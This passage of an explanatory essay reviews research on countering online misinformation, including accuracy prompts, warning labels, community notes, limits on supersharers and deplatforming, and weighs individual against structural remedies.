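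The same may be true of sharing misinformation. In the experiment by Calianos and colleagues, a reminder about accuracy helped some people, but a change in hostility did not. This is only weak evidence for the carelessness explanation, because a short experiment can change attention much more easily than hostility, and hostility may be hardest to reduce in the people who share the most fake news.

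### Labels, notes and suspended accounts

Platforms can also put warning labels on false claims. Fact-checkers' labels reduced sharing by more than 16 per cent even among people with little trust in fact-checkers. That effect is larger than accuracy prompts usually have, and it is surprising if partisans believe only their own side. But the labels may not have changed people's minds, because people may hold back to avoid the embarrassment of sharing a labelled claim with their followers.

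Fact-checkers cannot check everything. Lin and Pennycook cite an estimate that users posted 1.7 million pieces of content on Facebook every minute in 2022. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its professional fact-checkers with community notes, which are corrections written by users. A note appears prominently only if people from across the political spectrum find it helpful. This requirement should make it harder for partisans to dismiss a note as the other side's propaganda.

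In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that once a post on X had a note, users reposted it 46 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent. Those figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposting would have happened before the note appeared. The overall effect is therefore modest more because notes arrive late than because users are stubborn.

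Some remedies try to change which sources people see. Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues, in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, showed adverts to users of X who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The adverts encouraged them to follow a health institution or a health influencer, and some appealed to their independence of mind. The 28,582 users in the experiment did not change whom they followed. They may have distrusted the recommended accounts or ignored the adverts.

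Platforms can instead limit the accounts that share the most. Supersharers posted 80 per cent of the tweets linking to fake-news sites in the 2020 Twitter data, so halving their output would reduce the total by 40 per cent. If everyone else posted 6.3 per cent fewer of these tweets, which is the estimated effect of seeing accuracy adverts, the total would fall by little more than 1 per cent.

Twitter went further after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, suspending about 70,000 accounts. McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, found that misinformation declined afterwards, including among users who had followed the suspended accounts. They could not determine exactly how much of the decline the suspensions caused, because the riot and the change of president also affected what people talked about.

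If suspending a few accounts reduces the total amount of misinformation in circulation, then that amount depends at least partly on supply. The reduction does not show why the suspended users posted falsehoods, because removing either careless or hostile users would leave fewer false posts. Nor does it show why their followers believed them. Suspension also stops those users from posting true things, which is a serious drawback when the platform is wrong about what is false or when the question is still open.

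### Individuals or institutions?

Prompts, lessons and corrections are all meant to change how individuals behave. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, argue that behavioural research has too often directed attention to individuals and away from the systems they live in, and that this benefits companies. For example, a social media company might rather run adverts about critical thinking than make costly changes to its ranking system.

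Millar argues that even the best individual habits would bring only marginal improvements as long as people keep seeing false claims that suit their beliefs and come from people they trust. He accepts that educational remedies are compatible with structural ones and would probably do some good, but thinks they are not worth the expense.

The cost is not always high, however. The Instagram campaign paid $8.25 for every thousand times its video appeared. The boundary between the two kinds of remedy is also not very clear. Millar counts accuracy prompts as structural because they make the environment safer without changing anyone's character. But they work only by getting individuals to think, and *From emergence to amplification* classifies remedies that target people's sharing habits as individual.

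Small remedies can also achieve more together than any one alone. In the earlier example, each share of a rumour leads to 1.12 more. The table shows the effect of three modest changes.

| Change | New shares per share |
|---|---|
| None | 1.12 |
| 10% fewer viewers believe the rumour | 1.05 |
| Believers share it 10% less often | 1.04 |
| Each share reaches 10% fewer people | 1.01 |
| All three | 0.88 |

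The rumour keeps growing after any one of these changes and dies out after all three. ScienceUpFirst's *Tackling misinformation requires combatting it from all angles* (2022) describes research that similarly concluded that isolated measures are unlikely to be effective, but that combining them substantially reduces misinformation.

This answers the claim that individual remedies are useless, but not the worry that they reduce support for bigger reforms. That can happen in other areas of policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, found that people were less willing to support the tax when they could also choose to enrol households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told them how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. If people react to misinformation policy in the same way, advocates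 of accuracy prompts can limit the damage by saying openly that the adverts reduced sharing by only a few per cent.
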